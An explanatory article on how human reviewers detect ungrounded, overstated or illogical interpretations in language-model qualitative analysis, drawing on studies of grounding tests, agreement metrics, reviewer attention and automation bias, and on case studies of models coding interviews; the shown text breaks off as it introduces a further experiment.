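# How human reviewers catch ungrounded and illogical interpretations in language-model analysis

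## What a reviewer of a language model's analysis has to check

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce writing on request. Organisations now use these models to analyse documents that people once had to read in full. A researcher gives a model forty interview transcripts and gets back a list of themes with quotations under each. A government department submits several thousand public comments and gets a label for each one. Consultants use models to draft reports, and hospitals use them to turn consultations into clinical notes. In most of these settings, a person, here called the reviewer, checks the result before anyone relies on it and may accept, change or reject each part. The source material is the transcripts, comments or records that the model worked from.

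Many of the claims a reviewer checks are interpretations. The reviewer can confirm that an interview took place in March by looking at the file. But "Tenants have lost trust in the landlord" interprets what several people said, so the reviewer has to reread their words and judge whether they support it. A claim is grounded when the source material supports it well enough that a reader who opened the cited passage in context would accept it. An interpretation can sound plausible and still be ungrounded. It can also be illogical, meaning that the evidence offered for it is real but the conclusion does not follow.

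### A formal test for grounding

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines grounding in a way that annotators can apply. A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" when it meets four conditions. The system must provide a part P of the source material along with s. A reader must be able to tell what s means in its context. When s is restated to stand on its own, with words like "he" and "this" replaced by what they refer to, it must be a declarative claim. Finally, a generic hearer must be willing to affirm, at a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

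Their running example uses a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release month of his first solo album, November 1968. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album was released" passes because, although the paragraph doesn't state his age, anyone can work it out from the dates. "He was 25 years old" cannot pass until someone specifies who "he" is and when he was that age. Similarly, a reviewer cannot test a thematic finding such as "participants felt this strongly" until someone specifies which participants and what "this" was.

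Annotators had to mark a statement "not fully attributable" if it had misleading wording, missing context or even slight changes of detail, and one such span failed the whole output. The researchers hid the source while annotators judged whether a statement was clear, because people who can see the source tend to forgive vague wording.

The test doesn't check whether the source is correct, so a claim can pass and still be false because the interviewee was mistaken. It also checks only statements the model made, so it cannot detect a theme the model never mentioned. The generic hearer is an idealisation. Rashkin and colleagues gave each item to five annotators and used the majority answer, and they acknowledge that cultural background and subject knowledge influence the verdicts.

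### Seven kinds of error

Suppose a housing association interviews its tenants about repairs, and Tenant 12 gives this (invented) answer:

> The app's fine, I suppose. My daughter does it for me. In January the boiler was off for nine days, and after the third call I stopped ringing. My neighbour says they've given up on this block.

A model's account of that answer could go wrong in any of these ways.

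| Error | What the model might write | How a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation: words that nobody said | Tenant 12 said, "Nobody ever picks up the phone." | Search the transcript for the words |
| Misattribution: real content, wrong speaker | Tenant 12 believes the landlord has given up on the block. | Read the surrounding passage to see whose view it is |
| Overstatement: a claim broader or firmer than its source | Tenants wait more than a week for heating repairs. | Read the passage and count the cases behind the claim |
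| Over-reading: a meaning, emotion or theme with too little direct evidence | Tenant 12 feels humiliated at needing help with the app. | Read the passage and look for the words that carry the emotion |
| Oversimplification: a reading that flattens a mixed account | Tenant 12 is happy with the app. | Read the whole answer for hedges and qualifications |
| Omission: something important left out | A summary of the interview that covers only the app. | Read the whole source and look for each important point in the output |
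| Conclusion that does not follow from real evidence | Tenant 12 made no more calls after the third, so the repair was satisfactory. | Confirm the evidence, then test the inference by looking for other explanations |

These types of error overlap. "Tenant 12 is happy with the app" oversimplifies, overstates and leaves something out. For most purposes, the name a reviewer gives the error matters less than the kind of check that would have exposed it.

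Some of these errors are much more common than others. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three widely used AI tools with questions about 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. A few of the errors were fabricated quotations, but most were interpretive. The tools described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it indicated that, or stated a senator's opinion of TikTok's dangers as fact. One author did all the annotation and the tools date from mid-2025, so the rates are a rough guide at best, but the pattern is useful to a reviewer. Hagar and colleagues suggest asking whether the document makes the argument or only mentions the topic, who made the claim, and whether the text supports the model's description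 of it. They argue that interpretive errors are harder to spot than a wrong name or date because they fit the story the reader expects.

Overstatement has also been measured, at least in scientific summaries. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compares 4,900 summaries from ten models, now old, with the original texts. In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of generalising more broadly than the study supported.

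More capable models make fewer of the errors that a reviewer can see on the page. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on cancer research papers, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not invent or distort any information in 75 answers. Both still left information out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more than any other model tested.

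### Why omissions and bad inferences cost the most to check

A reviewer can search for a quotation in seconds and read the passage around it in perhaps a minute. To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the full transcripts, because nothing in the output marks where material is missing. Forty transcripts of 8,000 words each take about 21 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and the model was used to avoid that reading.

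Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that omissions are hard to catch because the question "Is anything missing?" gives a checker nothing concrete to look at. They propose listing the facts that the source establishes, then looking for each one in the output. They worked with medical consultations and used language models as the checkers. Their lists averaged between 25 and 33 core facts per consultation, so checking each fact would still be a fair amount of work for a person.

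Reviewers don't necessarily miss more errors when checking takes more effort. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. But a clinical note is short, and a doctor knows what ought to be in it. A reviewer with forty transcripts and no fixed expectation of what people will say has neither advantage.

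A correct label can also leave out something important. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) describes a case where a model labels a transcript as a food need, though the speaker also hints at danger or discrimination. The label is grounded and would pass the "according to" test, but it may omit the most serious part of what the person said. A reviewer who checks only whether the food label fits will approve it.

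Bad inferences take effort to catch for a different reason. Comparing the analysis with the transcript won't reveal them, because Tenant 12 did stop ringing after the third call, and the words are in the transcript. The error is in concluding from this that "the repair was satisfactory". To find it, the reviewer has to think of other explanations for the silence, then look for evidence elsewhere in the interview. Here the neighbour's remark in the next sentence makes it more likely that the tenant had given up. Research on proofreading fits this account. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* recounts that readers detect spelling mistakes more accurately than errors of meaning, because a spelling mistake is contained in one word, while an error of meaning shows only when the reader connects several words or sentences. Noise in the room impairs the search for errors of meaning but not the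 search for spelling mistakes.

### "Unsupported" and "not my reading"

Different analysts might label "I stopped ringing" as "resignation", "loss of trust" or "barriers to reporting faults". A careful reader could defend any of these from the passage, but not "humiliation". A reviewer who would have picked "resignation" can say so, but has no grounds for marking "loss of trust" as an error.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which classifies mistakes in answers about scholarly papers, also distinguishes errors from reasonable interpretations. One question was how a paper's qualitative findings complemented or contradicted its quantitative results. The model described how the interviews added nuance to the survey trends but did not match the findings one by one. The researchers counted that as a reasonable interpretation of the question.

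*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) has some of the best evidence on how often disagreement with a model comes down to a second defensible reading. Three trained people and five language models labelled 2,560 messages from teachers, using a codebook (the list of labels with their definitions) of 72 items. The researchers measured overlap as the number of labels that both sides chose divided by the number that either side chose. Overlap averaged 0.52 between two people but only 0.30 between a person and a model, which would usually count as evidence that the models did worse. An education researcher then compared pairs of label sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 comparisons of a person with a model where this judge had a preference, the judge chose the person's labels 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within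 chance.

The even split hides large differences between labels. The judge endorsed the label for teaching material adapted to pupils' levels 27% of the time when only a model had applied it and 86% of the time when only a person had, which suggests that the models were over-reading. For a label on English language skills, the pattern reversed, with 61% for the models and 30% for the people, who seem to have shared a habit of using it too rarely. These figures come from small counts and a single judge, who was choosing the better of two sets of labels rather than deciding whether each label had support. Still, they give reviewers a reason not to assume that a colleague's labels, or their own, are correct.

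### Measuring a review

Two rates describe how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer notices and corrects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong. There is a trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. Both rates will be high for a reviewer who rejects every reading that differs from their own, and low for one who accepts anything plausible.

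Studies of labelling more often use precision and recall. With a person's labels as the reference, precision is the share of the model's labels that the person also chose, and recall is the share of the person's labels that the model also chose. F1 combines the two in a single score from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the model assigns labels A and B to a passage, and the person assigns A, B and C. Both of the model's labels are on the person's list, so precision is 1. The model found two of the person's three labels, so recall is 2/3. F1 is (2 × 1 × 2/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3), which is 0.8.

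If the model's labels serve as the reference instead, precision and recall swap and F1 stays at 0.8. F1 measures agreement, so it cannot show whether C belonged there. Precision and recall are more informative separately than combined in F1. In the study by Liu and colleagues, human coders had also assigned 50.1% of the labels that GPT-4o, an older model, assigned, but GPT-4o found only 27.0% of the labels that the human coders assigned. GPT-4o left 40.7% of the messages with no label, while the human coders left 2.2%.

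Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If p is the share of cases on which two people agree and e is the share on which they would agree by luck, then:

kappa = (p − e) ÷ (1 − e)

If two analysts each apply the label "distrust" to 10 passages out of 100 and coincide on 5, they agree on 90 passages, the 5 that both labelled and the 85 that neither did. But two people applying the label at random, at the same rate, would agree on 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Shared absences inflate agreement more as codebooks grow. The teachers' messages received about 2 of the 72 possible labels on average, so roughly 97% of the labels were absent from each message. Almost anyone would have scored close to perfect if shared absences counted as agreement.

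Low kappa, meaning low agreement between graders after correcting for chance, sometimes reflects vague instructions more than poor judgment. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how serious missing medical details were, kappa was 0.177, barely above chance. It reached 0.662 with written grading rules, but the pair of models and the set of details had also changed.

### A review of 300 claims

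Suppose a report contains 300 claims, of which 15 are ungrounded, and a reviewer catches 60% of the ungrounded claims but also wrongly flags 4% of the 285 sound ones. The reviewer would then flag 9 ungrounded claims and about 11 sound ones.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded claims | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Sound claims | 11 | 274 | 285 |
| Total | 20 | 280 | 300 |

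Six ungrounded claims remain in the report. The error rate among the claims that pass has fallen from 5% to about 2%, but a reader told that "a person checked every claim" would probably expect a lower rate. Of the 20 flagged claims, 9 are ungrounded and 11 are sound. Deleting all 20 would lose the 11 sound findings, so each one needs to be checked against the source again.

Suppose the model improves until only 3 of the 300 claims are ungrounded. With the same two rates, the reviewer catches about 2 of them and flags about 12 sound claims, so only about one flag in seven is right. The report is better than before, but the reviewer's job feels worse, because they spend hours checking and most of their suspicions turn out to be mistaken.

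### Why rare errors slip past

That calculation assumed that the catch rate stays the same as errors become rarer, but experiments on visual search suggest that it would fall. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a well-known study in which people looked for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of trials, and missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of 40% or more in some experiments with untrained searchers, when targets appear in a tenth of trials or fewer. A 40% miss rate is equivalent to the 60% catch rate in the example above.

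People may miss rare targets partly because they are bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays and occasionally asked whether their thoughts had strayed. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

The effect is hard to reduce. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that had failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Becker and colleagues instead scattered known targets through the task and gave feedback on each. People then found more of the real targets, with hardly any extra false alarms, but the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted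 ones. If the same holds for documents, planting fake quotations in a report would help a reviewer catch other fake quotations but do little to help them notice omissions.

Adding reviewers may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people sorting images of blood cells, warns that annotators who all see the same low rate of positives tend to miss the same ones, so pooling their answers does not cancel the errors. All of this research concerns images, and reading an argument is slower and more deliberate than scanning an image for a target. But both tasks involve long stretches with nothing to flag, which make attention drift.

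### Anchoring and automation bias

Reviewers also start with the model's answer in front of them, which can cause anchoring, the pull of a first suggested answer on later judgment. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) showed that even an arbitrary number can have this effect. Subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the value in front of them and adjust it too little. That value can even be their own unfinished calculation. Students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave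 a median of 2,250, while others who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. A language model's label is much more credible than a number from a wheel, and researchers have since measured how much such labels influence the ones people choose.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who studied airline pilots, attribute it to people using a machine's cues instead of looking for themselves. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction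 that the gauges contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, and even rated the aid as less reliable than it was. Their overall scores were still better than those of students without the aid, at 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. A reviewer of text can make both kinds of error, because a model may omit a theme or assert one that the source contradicts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, finds complacency about automation in experts as well as novices, and finds that simple practice does not remove it. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered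 seeing confirming signals that had never appeared.

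## Researchers checking a model's reading of 75 interviews

In August 2025 a team at the University of Southampton used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model, to analyse 75 interviews that researchers had also analysed by hand. In *Multimorbidity and AI-enabled health and social care*, Hill, Keast and colleagues (2026) explain how they compared the two analyses. They also print two of Claude's readings that they rejected next to the participants' words, so readers can follow at least part of the reviewer's reasoning.

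Forty of the interviewees had multimorbidity (two or more long-term health conditions), and 35 were carers or professionals such as GPs and community support workers. The interviews lasted between 21 and 102 minutes and covered daily life, social care and an imagined AI tool for planning care. The researchers used thematic analysis, in which an analyst attaches short labels, called codes, to passages and then groups the codes into themes.

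### How the team compared the two analyses

The analysis had three layers, and the team used the same prompts for the human analysis and for Claude.

| Layer | What the analyst looks for | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Broad themes and recurring concerns | "What concerns do participants express about AI-enabled social care?" |
| Interpretive | Unspoken meanings, emotions and values | "Are there any implicit emotional responses or values evident in the text?" |
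| Integrative | Patterns across groups of people | "Compare differences in how patients vs professionals describe AI in care." |

Claude could process only a limited amount of text at once, so the team gave it about five transcripts at a time, in roughly 15 batches. They kept each transcript whole and interpreted the themes across the full set afterwards. Batching affects the integrative layer most, because five interviews may include too few patients or professionals to reveal a contrast between the two groups.

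One of the authors, Hajira Dambha-Miller, then mapped Claude's themes onto the human ones and discussed ambiguous cases with the other authors. Two themes could have the same meaning under different names, one could be broader than the other, or they could differ in emphasis. The team recorded convergence where Claude's framing resembled the human one, and divergence where Claude introduced an unsupported interpretation, merged distinct ideas or left out something central.

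Hill and colleagues kept a reading if it matched a human theme or offered a different framing that the transcripts supported. They dropped readings that overstated, misattributed or oversimplified what a participant meant. They report checking all of Claude's output against the transcripts, so a match with a human theme was not enough by itself.

The definition of divergence covers only faults, but most of the divergences that Hill and colleagues discuss are additions they found useful. Anyone who copies the method should record errors and new ideas separately, because a count that combines them will mean very little.

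### "Quiet resignation"

Participant 2 answered a question with "Yes, it can be", and explained that "there's nothing I can do" and "you can only move forward". Claude described this as "quiet resignation". After checking the wider transcript, the team decided the label overstated the emotion and dropped it.

"Resignation" has some support, because it can mean accepting something unwanted, and someone who says there is nothing they can do may well have done that. But a determined person could also say "you can only move forward", and so could someone who is tired of the subject. "Quiet" has less support, because it describes a manner of speaking, which the printed words don't indicate.

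A reviewer can't settle this from the sentence alone. They have to go back at least as far as the interviewer's question, since the answer makes little sense until they know what "it" is. They also have to find out what has happened to the participant, because the same words would read differently after a diagnosis, a bereavement or a cancelled appointment. They then need the rest of the interview. "Resignation" looks wrong if the participant goes on to describe plans and new arrangements, but more plausible if they mention several things they have stopped asking for.

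Hill and colleagues don't report what they found in the surrounding passage, and the participants didn't consent to sharing the transcripts, so nobody outside the team can repeat the check. Another careful reader might have kept "resignation" and deleted only "quiet". The rejection is a judgment about degree, and this is a borderline case between an unsupported reading and one the reviewer would not have chosen.

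The prompt may have contributed to the over-reading. A model asked whether a text contains implicit emotional responses is likely to find some, and the interpretive layer included that question for every batch. A reviewer who knows the prompt can tell where over-reading is likely.

### "Patients getting confused after discharge"

Participant 4 said that when people go into hospital and come out again, "it all changes", and they get very confused about what they are taking, what they are not taking and when their next medication review is. Claude summarised this as "patients getting confused after discharge". The team considered that an oversimplification and did not keep it as a theme.

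Here the reviewer needed to reread only one sentence, which supports every word of Claude's summary. "According to participant 4, patients get confused after discharge" would pass, or nearly pass, the grounding test that Rashkin and colleagues proposed. But the summary left out the cause participant 4 gave, that the hospital stay changes everything, and exactly what people are confused about. Without those details, the confusion seems to come from the patients themselves. A clinician might even take it as a medical sign, because older people often become confused during or after a hospital stay for reasons unrelated to their prescriptions.

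The full account suggests providing a clear list of current medicines and a date for the next review, but someone who read only the summary could just as easily arrange a memory test.

All codes leave something out, but this one fails as an interpretation because it omits the part of the passage that explains the rest. It would still work as an index entry for finding the passage again. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to compare the code with the original phrase by phrase and ask what each missing phrase added to the meaning.

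### "Cognitive overload" and other added readings

The human coders had found people repeating their histories to one clinician after another, managing appointments and struggling with online resources. Claude grouped these experiences under one idea, "cognitive overload". Hill and colleagues present this as one of the model's distinctive contributions, since the human analysis had recorded the experiences separately.

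It is hard to tell how new Claude's frame was, because one of the themes in the human analysis is also called "Cognitive overload and fragmentation" and Hill and colleagues don't explain the overlap. Under the human theme, they quote participant 33, who lists "the appointments, the meds, the forms" and adds "I lose track", which is good evidence of overload. The quotation they print with Claude's version is much weaker evidence, as are those printed with several other readings they credit to the model.

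| Reading that Claude added | Quotation printed with it | How well the quotation fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive overload from managing care | Participant 68: "so many things popping up that we sometimes get a bit of click fatigue" | Poorly. The speaker seems to be describing prompts on a computer screen. |
| "Invisible labour" that others rarely acknowledge | Participant 10: "I feel like I'm constantly chasing appointments. No one connects the dots." | Partly. It shows the work, but not that other people fail to notice it. |
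| Metaphors such as "maze" and "conveyor belt" as signs of distrust in the care system | Participant 47: "then you end up laying bear traps" | Poorly. The speaker is describing having no time to look after oneself. |
| Empathy as more important to many participants than practical gains from AI | Participant 36: "I could do with somebody who could understand or talk to." | Partly. One person's wish cannot show how many people rank empathy higher. |

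A journal article has room for only one or two quotations per theme, so the transcripts may contain better support. Some of the human themes also have quotations that don't fit them well. To illustrate the emotional labour of managing several conditions, Hill and colleagues quote someone who lost a carer during the pandemic and didn't know who to call, but that quotation is mainly about a lack of help.

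Labeling several different complaints "cognitive overload" implies that they share a cause: people have more to keep in mind than they can manage. That needs its own evidence, since having to repeat a medical history might be tedious or humiliating without overloading anyone. The reviewer should read each passage under the label and remove those that don't describe having too much to keep track of. If only a handful remain, the report should say that a handful of people felt this way.

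The reviewer should also look for people the label doesn't fit, such as someone who has a dozen appointments a month and copes well. Hill and colleagues looked for negative cases when themes touched on their own expectations, for instance that AI would benefit healthcare. It would be sensible to require the same search before keeping anything a model adds. The researchers acknowledge that further human analysis could have produced Claude's alternative framings, so a team that drops a doubtful one loses little.

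The article quotes a remark by participant 21 about an AI tool twice. In the human analysis it ends "is it helping or just profiling me?", and in Claude's it ends "actually helping or just profiling me?" Unless the participant said nearly the same thing twice, at least one version is not verbatim. The difference doesn't change the meaning, but a text search would have caught it, so even simple checks are worth automating.

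### What the study cannot measure

Hill and colleagues did not set out to evaluate the model formally, and they calculated no agreement scores. They don't report how many interpretations Claude produced or how many they rejected, so readers can't calculate a catch rate or a false alarm rate. The two rejected readings show that a reviewer can catch an overstatement and an oversimplification, but not how many similar readings got through. The poorly fitting quotations suggest that some may have.

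One person did most of the reviewing, and she had already worked through the human analysis. That made omissions much easier for her to find, because she could check whether Claude had missed any of the human themes. It may also have made her quicker to accept readings that resembled her own and more suspicious of the rest. A second reviewer who had read the transcripts but not the human themes would have helped separate these effects.

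Most people who check a model's work won't have a finished human analysis to compare it with. Hill and colleagues recommend models particularly for studies too large to analyse comfortably by hand, and nobody is likely to produce a human analysis of those.

### Going back to the transcripts

*Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues, 2025) used 167 interviews, about 1.3 million words, to study how each of 12 community health centres in the United States organised diabetes care. One researcher needed 20 hours to code three transcripts for four topics. At that rate, coding every interview for all 19 topics would have taken nearly two years of full-time work.

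Their system broke each topic into narrower questions, 177 in total. For each question, it retrieved passages that seemed relevant, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote three to five bullet points, each pairing a one-sentence summary with a quotation. A script then confirmed that every quotation appeared in the transcripts. This produced about 30 bullet points for each topic at each centre, nearly 7,000 altogether.

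Before relying on this output, the team compared it with manual coding of six interviews. The researcher and the model often chose the same quotations, but the model's summaries presented one person's remark as true of the whole centre. Ronaghi and colleagues attribute this to the retrieval step, which gave GPT-4o only fragments, whereas the researcher had read every transcript from the site. When a centre's transcripts contained nothing relevant to a topic, the system retrieved loosely related passages and the model summarised them, while the researcher noted that the material was absent and why.

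The script could not catch any of this because the quotations were real. So the researchers used the summaries to find promising passages and often returned to the original transcripts to interpret them. Each bullet point listed its source interview, which made going back quicker. The model also tended to report what centres did well and underreport problems, so the researchers paired each question with another about barriers.

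Ronaghi and colleagues don't report how many summaries were overgeneralised, and six interviews is a small test. Their experience still differs usefully from Southampton's. With no complete human analysis to compare against, they stopped approving the model's sentences one by one and used them to find the evidence instead. A reviewer who does this can still miss evidence that the retrieval step failed to find, but a bad summary does much less damage.

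### Fabricated quotations in repeated runs

A reviewer can work this way only if the quotations exist. *What can we learn from running qualitative analysis 129 times*, a consultant's report on workshops held in 2025, summarises 129 runs across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20b. All four models produced plausible themes but also made serious errors, including invented quotations and real ones credited to the wrong person.

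*What happens when you run the same AI qualitative research synthesis prompt* gives the most detailed public figures. It describes a workshop at which 31 researchers gave GPT-4o the same prompt and the same interviews. The outputs contained 5 to 18 themes, with a median of 10.5. The themes matched human ones fairly well, but when the researchers looked up the supporting quotations, each found some that the model had altered or made up. One participant concluded that checking the output was more work than doing the analysis. At a later workshop with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Proud consultant moment*, a participant noticed that all the quotations in her output came from the first quarter of the transcripts. Such an analysis would ignore most of what people said even if every quotation were genuine.

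The public summaries omit the share of quotations that were false, so "every participant found one" could describe a model that fabricates half its quotations or only a few lines per run. The models are also old, and newer ones fabricate less. The way researchers use a model matters too, as a dispute over another dataset suggests.

*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) describes a test of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot by a group led by Tanisha Jowsey. The group gave Copilot a complete set of interviews and focus groups about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, and asked for a full thematic analysis in one prompt. Copilot returned eight quotations, seven of them fabricated and one altered. Its themes covered the parents but not the practitioners who work with them. De Paoli reran the analysis with GPT-4o, coding one interview at a time and generating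 themes in a separate step. This produced 273 codes, each with a quotation, and six themes about practitioners. He found that 20 of the quotations also appeared in the original researchers' article.

De Paoli matched his themes to the original themes himself, mostly by name, so his rerun is weak evidence that the interpretations were good. The rerun is stronger evidence that asking for everything at once caused many of Copilot's failures. A reviewer who keeps finding invented quotations should probably change the procedure before checking more output.

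### Codes that paraphrase

Claude read too much into what participant 2 said, whereas Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) found that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to write codes that repeated or described what a student had said without interpreting it. Their paper, *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, compares the model's codes with a researcher's for interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support.

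One student worried that robots might have unintentional agendas "like sexism, racism, and ableism". The human code was "Concern over ableism and other biases", and Claude's was "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". Claude's code is grounded, but it leaves out ableism (prejudice against disabled people), which the student had named and which was relevant to a study of disabled students. Another student, who had anxiety, found the robot's hand movements overwhelming. Claude turned this into a code about "anxious users", which extends one person's experience to a group, much as GPT-4o had done with the health centres.

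There is little evidence for a general tendency. Markelius and colleagues selected six passages, the three where the human and model codes were most alike and the three where they differed most. One researcher rated the model's codes, knowing that the model had written them. Some of her ratings are questionable. One student said the robot was so lifelike that they took time to compose a question, but it then stopped them from continuing. The human code was "Lifelike", and Claude's was "Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking". The researcher gave Claude's code a low rating for interpretation, although it describes the student's complaint.

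Across the whole dataset, the model's sorting of passages into themes matched the researcher's only a little better than chance. The score was 0.231, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping. As with Liu and colleagues' labels for teachers' messages, low agreement doesn't show which reading was better.

Looking for supporting words in the passage exposes over-reading but not paraphrase, because a code that paraphrases the passage has obvious support. To catch paraphrase, the reviewer has to ask what the passage means for the research question and whether the code captures that meaning. A reviewer working quickly through a list of well-supported codes could easily skip this step.

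### The objection to delegating interpretation

Hill and colleagues describe their method as reflexive thematic analysis and follow Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed it. Braun and Clarke reject using language models for such analysis altogether. With three colleagues, they wrote an open letter on behalf of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025). They argue that reflexive analysis requires "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", so using generative AI for it contradicts the method. They call the technology "inappropriate in all phases" of such work. Goh (2026) quotes and disputes the letter in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*.

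The reasoning depends on the idea that in reflexive analysis, researchers make themes by reading the material repeatedly and questioning how their own background and assumptions shape what they notice. If the themes were already in the transcripts, it would hardly matter who found them, and a reviewer could check the results. But a researcher who receives finished themes from a model has skipped the reading and questioning. Checking the themes against the transcripts will show whether they have support, but it won't give the researcher the understanding that the method exists to produce. On this view, a model's analysis could pass every check for grounding and still not be a reflexive analysis.

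The letter also objects on social and environmental grounds, which better checking would not address. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, oppose using these models in qualitative research generally, because of poor documentation, commercial secrecy and wrong outputs. Their objections depend more on the particular tool. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, reply that many models are open and that scholars can configure them for their own purposes.

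Other researchers accept much of the letter's account of interpretation but reject its conclusion. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that outright refusal would stop methods from developing and reflects a misunderstanding of how people now use the tools. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning and reflexivity but distinguishes AI-led analysis from human-led practices. In human-led practices, a researcher can form their own interpretation first and then consider the model's suggestions as they might a colleague's. Hill and colleagues similarly advise treating a model's output as "candidate interpretations".

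The objection largely doesn't apply to a second reader of this kind, because the researcher has delegated nothing. But it also saves little time, since somebody still has to read all the interviews. The disagreement is sharper when the model analyses the interviews first and a person amends the result. Teams with more transcripts than they can read will be tempted to work this way. De Paoli suggests judging the combined work of person and model by whether it comes close enough to a human analyst's. That is a reasonable test for a report on what patients want from social care. Someone who thinks the researcher's own engagement is the point won't be persuaded by it, because two analyses can look alike even when only one of the researchers has read the interviews.

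*The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies published up to May 2025 and found human verification in 97% of them. "Human verification" could mean anything from rereading every transcript to glancing at a list of themes. In 43 studies the model acted as an assistant or second coder, and in 37 researchers ran human and model analyses side by side. Agreement between people and models ranged from 36% to 99%.

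### What researchers reflect on when the model goes first

Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace watched 18 qualitative researchers use a tool called *DeTAILS*. At each stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro first proposed codes or themes for 30 Reddit discussions, and the researcher could then edit, move or delete them. The tool discarded any quotation that did not appear word for word in the source.

The researchers changed very little. The median F1 between the model's output and each researcher's final version was 0.96 for the initial coding and 0.99 when the tool applied the revised codebook more widely. For the themes, F1 was 1.00 for all 18 researchers, so none of them changed how the model had grouped the codes. Scoring in the coding stages gave partial credit for similar wording, which raises those figures somewhat.

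Sharma and colleagues interpret the scores as strong alignment between the model and the researchers. But the researchers were amending the model's answer rather than producing their own, so the scores would have been the same if they had accepted it without scrutiny. The study had no planted errors and no independent analysis for comparison. Some participants did object to particular outputs. One agreed with a code but thought the quotation under it didn't match, and another found the chosen quotations "a bit less nuanced, a little less personal".

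In the interviews, the researchers described reflection mostly as checking the tool. They asked whether a code was accurate or a quotation fitted, and spent less effort questioning the assumptions they brought to the material. Sharma and colleagues had hoped to support reflexive thematic analysis but concluded that the tool fell short. The design was part of the cause. Changes to codes carried forward into themes, but changes to themes did not carry back to codes, so the tool gave people little reason to reconsider their earlier decisions.

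That finding gives the open letter some empirical support. However, Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group working by hand, and a single session of about two hours leaves little time for deep reflection with or without a model. The researchers finished in about 33 minutes on average and rated the tool as highly useful. One of the more experienced researchers said she would probably spend a week checking the results if she were using them in a real study.

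## An experiment with people who saw a model's labels before choosing their own

The DeTAILS study had no comparison group doing the same work without the model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment that included one. The researchers preregistered it, putting their hypotheses and methods on record before collecting data.

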